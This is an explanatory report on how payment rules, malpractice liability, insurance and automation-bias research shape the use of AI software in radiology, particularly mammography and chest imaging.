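From 2001, Medicare paid about $7 more for a screening mammogram if the radiologist used computer-aided detection software, which the FDA had approved for mammograms in 1998, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. By 2010, radiologists were using the software on about 74% of US mammograms. Large studies in ordinary clinics found that it led to more follow-up tests without finding more cancers, and Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018. Mammography billing codes now include computer-aided detection, and the fee is the same whether or not the clinic uses it.

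A clinic that read 10,000 Medicare mammograms a year would have collected an extra $70,000 a year, whether the software found 50 additional cancers or none. Once a clinic had bought the equipment, it also had a financial reason to keep using it as the evidence for it got worse.

The payment probably doesn't explain all of the software's spread. Early trials were promising, and Medicare covers only some of the women who have mammograms. But European screening programs, which had no such add-on payment and already relied on two readers, used the software much less.

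Medicare may sometimes have reason to pay for a tool before anybody has proved its benefit. If nobody pays, few clinics will use the tool, and researchers will struggle to learn how it performs outside trials. It would be better to pay clinics that report how many cancers they find and how many healthy women they recall, and to end the payments on a set date unless the results are good. For about 17 years, Medicare instead paid for use of the mammography software.

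CMS is now asking for more evidence in another program, which normally pays hospitals a fixed amount for an inpatient stay, with temporary add-ons for some new technologies. For fiscal year 2027, it approved an add-on of up to $137.53 per case for an AI tool that triages CT scans, according to the American College of Radiology. Devices with the FDA's breakthrough designation have been able to get these add-ons without showing that they substantially improve care. Starting with applications for fiscal year 2028, every applicant will have to show substantial improvement.

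### Fixed budgets and salaries

Medicare's fee schedule is a form of fee-for-service, in which the payer pays separately for each service. If AI lets a radiology practice read more scans in a day, the practice bills for more scans, and the payer saves nothing until it lowers the fee. In CMS's announcement of the final 2027 fee schedule, Administrator Mehmet Oz complained that fee-for-service has "rewarded volume over value".

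A health system with a fixed budget and salaried radiologists has different incentives, because every scan a radiologist no longer has to read frees paid time for other work, including auditing the software. The clearest saving is in breast screening programs where two readers interpret each mammogram. Suppose a program screens 100,000 women a year and each reading takes one minute. Replacing one of the two readers with software would save about 1,670 hours, or roughly one full-time radiologist, minus the cost of the software and of settling any extra disagreements. A human would still read every mammogram. Most US clinics use only one reader, so the same software would add a cost there unless it replaced the only physician reading the image.

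### Does payment keep the physician in place?

One explanation for the physician's continued role is that radiologists and hospitals are protecting their income, and safety is mostly a justification. Medicare's rules give this some support, since Medicare pays for individual interpretations by physicians but pays nothing for a chest X-ray result that software issues alone. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) reports that MedScout, a market-data company, found that reimbursement determines which imaging AI reaches wide use. MedScout also found that hospitals are buying AI to cope with a shortage of radiologists rather than to replace them, which suggests that protecting radiologists' fees isn't the hospitals' main concern.

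Salaried systems are a better test of whether payment alone keeps humans reading scans, and they suggest that it does not. The US Veterans Health Administration pays its radiologists salaries from a federal budget, and physicians still interpret its scans. Britain's National Health Service also pays salaries, and it has too few radiologists, so it would benefit from dropping unnecessary readings. For decades it has let specially trained radiographers, who are not physicians, report many X-rays, but it has generally kept a human reader. This suggests that US payment and licensing rules help explain why the reader must be a physician, while other concerns, including safety and liability, explain why there is a human reader at all.

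The retinal code also shows that payment can change once a regulator accepts autonomous software. The FDA authorized IDx-DR in 2018, and the billing code followed in 2021. Payment rules didn't prevent the authorization, but the three-year gap probably slowed adoption.

Payment and safety are hard to separate completely, because payment affects which evidence companies collect. A company that expects to earn money only from software used by physicians has little reason to run an expensive trial of that software working alone. The lack of such trials is then a legitimate safety argument for keeping the physician. Separating the two more cleanly would require an autonomous X-ray program that the FDA had authorized but Medicare wouldn't pay for. If the Veterans Health Administration adopted it and fee-for-service hospitals didn't, payment would be the most likely reason.

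## Who is liable when the AI or the radiologist is wrong

Suppose the radiologist never mentions the nodule in the man's left lung, and two years later it turns out to be cancer. In the US, the man would probably sue for negligence. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) write in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that a patient must prove that the physician owed a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused an injury.

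The radiologist's signature nearly settles the question of duty, because it shows who took on the interpretation. It also shows the man's lawyer whom to sue. It doesn't show a breach, because the standard of care is what a reasonably competent radiologist would have done, and competent radiologists miss things. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* distinguishes an understandable miss from a negligent one, but notes that the difference is hard to explain to a jury. It quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that jurors can see an abnormality once somebody points it out, and then find it hard to excuse a specialist who missed it.

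Causation can defeat a claim even when the reading was careless. If an early diagnosis would have given a patient a 70% chance of survival and he dies after a delayed one, his family can argue that he would more likely than not have lived. If his chance was only 40% even with an early diagnosis, he would probably have died anyway, and under the traditional rule the family gets nothing, although some states compensate patients for a lost chance.

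Missed findings are the main legal risk in radiology. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports that, in an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases, 71.3% of radiology claims involved a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. Payments in radiology cases averaged $344,197 between 2010 and 2025. A radiologist paid about $10 per chest X-ray would have to read about 34,000 to earn that much.

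### Who could be sued over one cancer

Adding software creates four possible outcomes for a patient who has cancer.

| AI suggestion | Signed report | Whom the patient could sue, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the nodule | Mentions it | Nobody over the reading. If no one acts on the report, the ordering doctor for negligent follow-up, or the radiologist if she communicated the finding badly |
| Flags the nodule | Leaves it out | The radiologist for negligence, with the flag as evidence; her employer, which is liable for its employees' negligence. The maker is an unlikely target because its software worked |
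| Doesn't flag it | Mentions it | The same people as when both find it. The software's miss did no harm, unless a triage program left the study waiting |
| Doesn't flag it | Leaves it out | The radiologist for negligence; her employer; the maker for a defective product or negligent design; perhaps the hospital for choosing or monitoring the software carelessly |

An AI flag that the radiologist rejected is useful to the patient's lawyer. The malpractice insurer ProAssurance's *AI in Healthcare* (2025) warns that most malpractice lawsuits now include a demand for electronic records and metadata. The warning concerns programs that take notes during appointments, but a lawyer could also demand a stored AI result or a log of how long the radiologist had the X-ray open. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep AI findings permanently with the images. The American College of Radiology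 advises against storing unused AI output. Following that advice would keep some evidence out of court, but the hospital would lose data it needs to audit the software.

If the radiologist and the software both missed the nodule, she can't defend herself simply by saying that she agreed with the software. She is still judged by what a competent radiologist would have seen in the image. A patient might even sue a radiologist who used no AI, arguing that competent radiologists now use it. That argument will get stronger if most departments adopt the same tool.

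False alarms can also injure patients. Suppose the man has no cancer, but the program marks a harmless shadow and the radiologist reports it as a nodule. A CT scan is inconclusive, and a needle biopsy collapses his lung. He could sue the radiologist if a competent colleague would have recognized the shadow as harmless, and the program's maker if the program was defective. But most false alarms end with a reassuring CT scan, and a few days of worry rarely justify the cost of a lawsuit. When there is a serious injury, the doctor who chose the biopsy also contributed to it. A radiologist who cared only about avoiding lawsuits would therefore report doubtful nodules.

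### Experiments with mock jurors

Most malpractice cases settle privately, and few have involved medical AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical cases. In an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues gave more than 1,300 people malpractice cases in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality. The participants judged the radiologist more harshly when AI had found the abnormality. Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that a radiologist who misses something AI correctly finds could be worse off than one who misses it without AI.

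Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong, which made them more lenient, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* Error rates matter because even an accurate program's flags can be mostly false alarms when a condition is rare. A juror who hears only about the flag the radiologist wrongly dismissed might think the program was nearly always right.

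The same group then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects the verdict. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient received a drug that makes bleeding worse, suffered irreversible brain damage and sued.

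The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two versions, in which the radiologist's mistake and the patient's injury were the same. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI result, 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (53%) did.

Jurors may have taken the first, independent reading as a sign of care, but the study didn't investigate their reasons. A small majority still sided with the patient even when the radiologist had read the images first without AI. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether an independent first reading would help when the AI also misses the abnormality. With AI that drafts reports, reading first would also use up much of the time the AI saves.

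Experiments on treatment decisions have had similar results. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician who had accepted or rejected AI advice on a chemotherapy dose and whose patient then came to harm. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

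When the AI recommended the standard dose, US participants rated physicians who accepted it 5.45 on average and those who rejected it 4.74. German physicians rated the same decisions 6.03 and 5.31. German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so the preference for physicians who follow AI matters beyond lay juries. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, US participants rated accepting it (5.16) and rejecting it (5.03) about the same. Every decision scored above the midpoint of the scale.

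None of these participants sat through a trial, heard rival experts explain the scan, or deliberated with other jurors. The radiology experiments also focused on the radiologist's conduct, but a real jury may also be able to blame a company. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) summarizes earlier research by Hans, which found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. The experiments are better evidence of what makes jurors more or less sympathetic to a radiologist than of how often patients would win.

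### Why it is harder to sue the maker in the US

A patient can sue a software company for negligence or try strict product liability, under which a company pays for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. Strict liability depends on whether software is a product or a service, and *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) describes US law on that question as ill-defined.

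The patient also has to prove a defect. Many states require evidence that a safer design was feasible, and the company holds most of the test data. One missed nodule isn't enough to prove a defect, because a program labeled as finding 90% of nodules will miss one in ten when it works exactly as described. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* adds that opaque software makes it hard to establish what caused an error.

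The radiologist's role also helps the company defend itself against liability. Most states apply a "learned intermediary" rule to prescription drugs and many medical devices, under which a maker has to warn the physician rather than the patient. A company that told radiologists about its program's weaknesses has therefore probably met its duty to warn. It can also argue that the radiologist should have searched the whole X-ray because, under its device category, CADe software doesn't replace a radiologist's review. *Explainability matters* (2025) concludes that makers have less liability when a human user is always in control. A radiologist who takes the blame for software she couldn't inspect or correct would be in what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

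Patients can generally sue the makers of radiology AI despite FDA review, though they may have trouble winning. Most radiology AI reaches the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, and in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) the US Supreme Court allowed claims over a device cleared that way. The Court later blocked most state-law claims over devices with premarket approval, a different route, in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008).

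### What changes in the European Union

The EU's previous product liability law dates from 1985, and lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. Its replacement, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), explicitly includes software. It applies to products that enter the market or first go into use after December 8, 2026, while the old law still governs earlier ones. Several of its rules weaken the protection that a maker gets from the radiologist's signature:

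- A third party's mistake doesn't reduce what the maker owes the patient. If a defective program and a careless radiologist together cause the harm, the patient can claim the full amount from the maker, which may then seek a share from her under national law.
- If the patient has a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
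- A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that they are likely. The maker can try to rebut the presumption.
- The maker remains liable for defects that come from its software updates, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety.
- No contract can limit the patient's rights against the maker.

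The patient still has to show that the program was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a "for assistance only" label affects those expectations. But courts must also consider a product's foreseeable use. A patient's lawyer could argue that radiologists will foreseeably trust the program too much, citing the FDA's doubts that they notice errors in time.

The directive could also make hospitals liable as manufacturers. Its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, which could cover a hospital that builds its own nodule detector. A hospital that substantially modifies a program it bought and then puts it into use could also be liable.

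National governments have to write the directive into their own laws. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), Germany's parliament passed its version in October 2026, but Austria's was still a draft on December 4. Until Austria passes its law, an Austrian patient generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself.

The directive leaves claims against the radiologist to national negligence law. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped people prove fault in cases involving AI, but the European Commission withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are split over them. Radiologists are also divided. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected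 the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favored sharing it with the manufacturer.

### What insurance and contracts cover

A Works in Progress article argues that malpractice insurers help keep radiologists in place. It says standard contracts now often cover only interpretations that a licensed physician has reviewed, but it doesn't name a policy with that wording. It also says that one insurer, Berkley, has an "Absolute AI Exclusion". That exclusion exists, but National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* says Berkley intends it for policies that cover company directors, professional errors and omissions, and managers of other people's money. It is therefore weak evidence about the malpractice insurance that radiologists buy.

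Medical Protection, a UK-based organization that defends and indemnifies doctors, offers help with cases involving AI only if "a human remains as the decision maker" (*New policy*, 2025). It excludes fully autonomous systems, which it defines as those over which no clinician keeps oversight or the final decision. The policy doesn't require a signature, but a signed report would be an obvious way to show that a physician had made the decision. A radiologist who signed without looking at the images might have more trouble showing this.

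The same policy excludes product liability claims, including those arising from a system's "failure, defects, or technical limitations". If a patient sues a radiologist for carelessly trusting a faulty program, the claim might seem both covered and excluded. The sensible reading is that Medical Protection covers her judgment but not the program's design, though this could easily be disputed.

Not all US malpractice insurers impose such conditions. Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company told Medical Economics (2025) that the insurer had no AI exclusion and would still defend a physician if AI played a role in a claim. She said other insurers were adding special terms, particularly for practices that rely heavily on AI. Insurance therefore gives some physicians a strong reason to keep making the final decision, but the evidence doesn't show that every malpractice policy requires it.

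Hospitals and software companies also buy other kinds of insurance. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers are narrowing AI coverage in each type of policy separately. A company could hold several policies, none of which covers a particular AI error.

Contracts between hospitals and software companies determine who ultimately pays. A company can promise to indemnify the hospital, meaning it will cover the hospital's losses, as the maker of IDx-DR does for clinics that follow the product's label. It can also disclaim responsibility. Rishi Seth, a radiologist who works for the software company Rad AI, writes in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* that vendors explicitly disclaim responsibility for diagnosis. He argues that if a hospital removed the radiologist, the hospital, the treating doctor and the vendor might each blame the others.

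Seth's employer sells software to radiologists, so it benefits when radiologists keep their jobs, but his point about contracts is reasonable. A disclaimer doesn't bind the patient, who never agreed to it, but it can still leave the hospital or the radiologist's insurer paying for a program's mistake.

### Does liability cause defensive reading?

A radiologist can be sued whether she overrules the software or follows it. The patient's lawyer can argue that even the computer saw the cancer if she dismissed a correct flag, or that she let a machine do her job if she accepted a wrong suggestion. The mock-juror experiments suggest that the first accusation is more damaging. They provide less evidence about a radiologist who follows a false alarm, because the patients in the radiology cases really were ill.

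This could lead to defensive reading, in which radiologists report findings they don't believe in, or order extra tests, to protect themselves. Grayson Baird, who co-authored the radiology experiments, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have reason not to disagree with AI, because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Patients would then face the anxiety and discomfort of unnecessary follow-up, and everyone would share the expense. But the experiments measured what jurors thought and didn't have radiologists read scans, so they don't show whether radiologists would act this way.

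The other evidence is also indirect. In a survey of members of the Society of Breast Imaging that *Radiologist burnout* cites, more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) describes interviews with ten physicians. Several already practiced defensively, for example by consulting other specialists before prescribing a drug, and all ten worried about physicians who rely on AI without thinking critically. One didn't know whether recording that they had accepted or rejected an AI recommendation would help or hurt them in a lawsuit. These physicians were discussing treatment, and a sample of ten is too small to show how common such worries are.

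The older mammography software led to more follow-up tests without finding more cancers. Radiologists may have ordered the tests defensively, for fear of being sued, or because they sincerely believed the software's false marks. To tell which, researchers could randomly vary whether the hospital keeps a record of each AI flag, and tell radiologists in advance whether it will. If radiologists recalled more patients when the flag was kept on file, legal fear would be the likely reason, because the software and the images would be the same in both groups.

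## How wrong AI suggestions change what radiologists see and report

The mock-juror experiments measured how people judge a radiologist after a mistake. Other researchers have studied how AI contributes to such mistakes by giving radiologists wrong suggestions and recording what they report.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or the absence of one, when one's own judgment would have been better. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the radiologist misses something because the software missed it. For example, the radiologist may overlook the nodule in the left lung of the man with chest pain if the detection program marks nothing there. In a commission error, the radiologist accepts a false suggestion, for example by reporting a harmless shadow as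 a nodule because the program drew a box around it.

A radiologist may make the same error as the software without being influenced by it. A cancer that the software misses may be so faint that most radiologists would miss it too. The most informative experiments therefore also test radiologists on the same images without AI.

### Accepting a wrong answer

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a BI-RADS category. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

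| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of these mammograms wrong. They averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious the image was.

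These figures probably overstate the danger to patients. A radiologist who chooses category 1 (nothing to report) for a harmless cyst that belongs in category 2 (a benign finding) has made an error, but the woman goes back to routine screening either way. The figures also compare readings with right and wrong suggestions, not readings with and without AI, so some of the drop could come from harder mammograms.

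*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a better-controlled test of commission errors, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans with and without AI. When the AI falsely marked a normal vessel, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. Among moderately experienced readers it fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

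In a Milan study of mammography, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

People may follow bad advice from humans as readily as bad advice from AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under both labels. A senior physician checking a resident's draft may therefore face much the same problem as one checking an AI's draft.

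### Missing what the software missed

Evidence of omission errors goes back to the mammography software that preceded modern AI. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 British readers mammograms from 60 women, with a detection program's marks. Thirty of the women had cancer, and the researchers chose the cases so that the program missed 20 of the 30. Another 19 readers saw the same mammograms without the marks.

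When the program left a cancer patient's mammogram unmarked, readers who used the program recalled her 21% of the time, compared with 46% for readers without it. When the program marked only the wrong places, the rates were 53% and 66%. Excluding six cancers that were probably invisible on the images, the rates for unmarked mammograms still differed, at 33% and 54%. The researchers didn't assign readers to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in skill.

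Some of the readers didn't notice that the program was performing badly. They had all used it in an earlier trial, where it missed about a third of cancers, but here it missed two-thirds. Ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire about the difference. Four thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer of them seemed distracting. These answers make the FDA's doubt that radiologists notice software errors in time look reasonable.

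The readers had reason to trust the program, however. In earlier tests it had found about 90% of cancers while placing about two marks per case, most of them false. A mammogram with no marks was therefore rare and probably free of cancer. Relying on the absence of marks works well in most cases, but it fails when the program misses a cancer.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a University of Nottingham study, provides the most direct recent evidence. It tested ten readers from England's breast screening program, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms unaided while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with commercial AI from Lunit, which marked any region it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. The AI missed cancer in 14 of the 40 women who had it and raised false alarms on 14 of the 20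 healthy women.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% unaided (about ten cancers) and 39% with AI (five or six). Remembering the images from the first round would have helped readers in the second, so memory can't easily explain the drop.

The false alarms had the opposite effect from what automation bias predicts. Among healthy women whose mammograms the AI had wrongly marked, specificity rose from 21% unaided to 39% with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one such mammogram, which the AI gave marks scoring 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious when reading alone, but only two did so with AI. A low score may have reassured readers about a spot that had worried them.

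The eye-tracking results suggest that readers also searched less. On cancers the AI missed, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. On the AI's false alarms, their average pause shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Taib said in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) that reduced search had led to undetected lesions.

But fixations fell by only about 6%, while the readers' sensitivity fell by nearly half, so reduced search may be only part of the explanation. Alberdi and colleagues proposed a second mechanism, in which a reader sees an ambiguous spot, notices that the program hasn't marked it and decides it must be harmless. Telling radiologists to search the whole image would do little to prevent this error, because they have already found the spot.

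Narrower attention can also be useful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half from women with cancer. With AI, the radiologists looked at less of the breast but spent longer on the cancers, and their overall accuracy improved. The AI in this study directed them to the right places more often than not, whereas the Nottingham researchers had filled their test set with AI mistakes.

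That selection is the main reason not to apply the 39% directly to a clinic. The sample was also small, with ten readers and 14 missed cancers, the readers had little experience with AI, and the study used one company's software. In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, which could make the bias weaker or stronger. Readers might search more carefully when they are responsible for a real patient, or they might trust the software more after months in which it was nearly always right when it marked nothing.

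### From catch rates to missed cancers

Suppose 1,000 women with cancer attend screening and the AI misses 150 of them. If readers accept every correct flag, the only cancers that can slip through are those 150, and the number that do depends on how many the readers catch:

final misses = AI misses × (1 − the signer's catch rate on those misses)

| AI misses | Signer's catch rate | Final misses |
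|---|---|---|
| 150 | 71% | about 44 |
| 150 | 39% | about 92 |
| 75 | 39% | about 46 |

If readers' catch rate falls from 71% to 39%, 48 more women leave with an undetected cancer. The last row shows what could happen after an upgrade that halves the AI's misses. If readers trust the better software so much that their catch rate falls to 39%, about as many cancers go undetected as before the upgrade, even though a company that tested only the software would report a large improvement.

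Radiologists with automation bias can still do better with AI than without it. In this example, the AI finds 850 cancers. If unaided radiologists would miss more than about 6% of those, the AI's flags prevent more missed cancers than the bias causes. The unaided readers in the 2004 study missed 10% of the cancers that the program marked correctly. At that rate, radiologists would miss 129 cancers working alone (85 of the 850 and 44 of the other 150), compared with 92 when using the AI.

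The formula doesn't count the cancers that radiologists miss by rejecting correct flags. Each 1% of correct flags they reject adds 8.5 missed cancers. In the 2004 study, readers who had the program's marks still failed to recall 19% of the women whose cancers it had marked correctly. Those cases were difficult, but at that rate rejected flags would add about 160 missed cancers, more than the 92 missed when the software fails.

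### When radiologists neglect good advice

In the largest experiment on this problem, the economists Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of various abnormalities on chest X-rays (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026, first circulated in 2023). The radiologists sometimes had the patient's clinical history, an AI program's probabilities, or both. Since most chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers compared each answer with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

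The AI, which dates from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure. The clinical history did improve accuracy, so radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

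The researchers found that radiologists made two mistakes. The first was automation neglect, which means giving the AI's predictions too little weight. Neglect alone would only have reduced the AI's benefit, because even a small move toward good advice is an improvement. The second was treating the AI's opinion as independent of their own, even though both came from the same image. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 60%, and the AI also gives 60% based on the same shadow. She would be counting the shadow twice if she then raised her estimate to 80%.

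The same radiologist can show both neglect and automation bias. If she shifts her judgment slightly toward every AI suggestion, she benefits too little from the good ones, and the bad ones still make her less accurate. She can follow the AI when it is wrong even if she doesn't trust it too much on average.

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) used data from 140 radiologists in the same experiment to study who benefits from AI. Some radiologists improved with AI and others got worse. Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools didn't predict who improved, and less skilled radiologists didn't reliably gain more than others.

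The AI's accuracy mattered much more. On a scale from 0 to 100, radiologists' errors shrank by 0.7 points on average when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the correct one, and grew by about 17 points when it was off by more than 80. The AI was rarely that wrong, so these cases barely affect an average, but they are the ones a radiologist is supposed to catch before signing.

Experience gave some protection in the Dratsch and aneurysm experiments but had no clear effect among the chest radiologists. The chest radiologists also did worse when the AI's probability was too high than when it was too low, whereas the Nottingham mammography readers coped well with false alarms and badly with misses. This may be partly because a probability of 15% still gives the radiologist something to consider, while a detection program that misses a cancer shows nothing.

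Newer software doesn't necessarily solve the problem. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes a prospective study of four commercial tools in which none made radiologists more accurate and false positives increased.

### Errors in drafted reports

Researchers have much less evidence on how often radiologists correct a wrong draft. The experiment closest to real signing is *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), a pilot study. One radiologist and two residents reported on 20 chest CT scans, starting either from a simulated AI draft or from a standard template that describes a normal chest. The researchers used GPT-4 to write the drafts from the original reports and add one to three errors to half of them.

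Reports that started as AI drafts ended up with an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors, compared with 0.38 for reports that started from the template, a difference that chance could explain. The drafts contained an average of at least 0.5 planted errors each, so the readers probably corrected many of them. The study doesn't report how many, and some planted errors may have been too minor to count as clinically significant.

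The setup also made invented findings easier to catch, but not missing ones, because the screen highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, right or wrong. The comparison was lenient too, because a template describing a normal chest is itself a draft that omits every abnormality. Four of the seven authors worked part-time for the company a2z Radiology AI.

People whose only task is to find errors give a rough idea of what signers could achieve. For *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists audited reports without knowing how many errors the researchers had planted. They recorded an average of 1.3 errors in reports with one or two planted errors, 2.7 with three or four, and 4.2 with five to seven. The recorded errors weren't always the planted ones, so these averages aren't catch rates. The researchers had meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged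 71% of the invented findings insignificant. A busy signer might well leave such a finding in the report.

*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which Gertz and colleagues planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right confusions in 200 reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, GPT-4 caught 82.7%, and less senior radiologists and residents caught 80.0%. A program could therefore take over some of the proofreading. But checking the text alone can't reveal that a well-written draft has left out a nodule visible on the image.

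Radiologists may also check less as they get used to a drafting tool. When five radiologists used one on 756 chest X-rays, the share of drafts they approved without changes rose over time, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. The researchers thought this suggested growing confidence, but the share could have risen either because the radiologists learned which wording differences didn't matter or because they stopped looking as hard.

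Radiologists also disagree about what needs correcting. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed AI and human reports and often chose different sentences to change. Their agreement on how serious each report's errors were was 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

AI drafts can still make reports more accurate overall. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting* describes a study of 35 bedside chest X-rays in which eight readers were more accurate when AI had filled in a structured report for them, and novices gained the most. Yesil's *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (2026) describes an evaluation of Aidoc's First Read on more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays, in which radiologists made significantly fewer major errors with the drafts. But the total number of errors doesn't show how many of the drafts'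 own errors radiologists missed. To measure that, researchers could plant known errors in drafts, including omissions, have radiologists check the drafts against the images at their normal speed, and count the planted errors left in the signed reports.

### Which remedies work

One remedy is to have radiologists read the image before they see the AI's answer. Wu recommends this for trainees, who may otherwise never develop the skill to disagree with the AI. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which participants who searched a mammogram before seeing the computer's marks missed fewer cancers overall than those who saw the marks from the start, and raised no more false alarms. However, when the marks were correct, the participants who searched first missed 11% of cancers, compared with 6% for the others.

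That drawback could be large in practice. In the example of 1,000 cancers, if radiologists failed to act on another 5% of the AI's 850 correct flags, they would miss about 43 more cancers. This would nearly cancel the 48 additional cancers caught by raising the catch rate from 39% to 71%. The figures come from different experiments, so the calculation is only illustrative, but it shows why a remedy has to be tested on the AI's correct suggestions as well as its wrong ones.

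Telling radiologists to read first is probably not enough. Readers in the 2004 study were told to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the program's marks, yet they still missed more of the cancers that the program missed than readers without it did. Software that hides its output until the radiologist has recorded an answer would at least enforce the order. In one arm of their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues showed the AI's predictions only after radiologists had given an unaided answer. They found no evidence that the order of information affected diagnostic quality.

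Dratsch suggested showing radiologists how confident the AI is and teaching them how it reasons. Confidence scores have a mixed record. The chest radiologists saw probabilities and did worse when these were uncertain, which is when a warning should help. The Nottingham readers also saw scores, but only on regions the AI had marked, so a score couldn't warn them about a cancer the AI had missed.

A warning about the whole image might work better. In *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) reports on mammography software that estimates how reliable its own interpretation is. When the software was used, sensitivity was 93%, and 94.6% of negative results were correct. Those figures don't show whether radiologists catch more of the software's errors when they see the estimate.

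The evidence that explanations protect clinicians from a model's errors is weaker still. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians' accuracy rose by more than four percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. But the researchers noted a lack of data showing that explanations limit the harm when the model is wrong.

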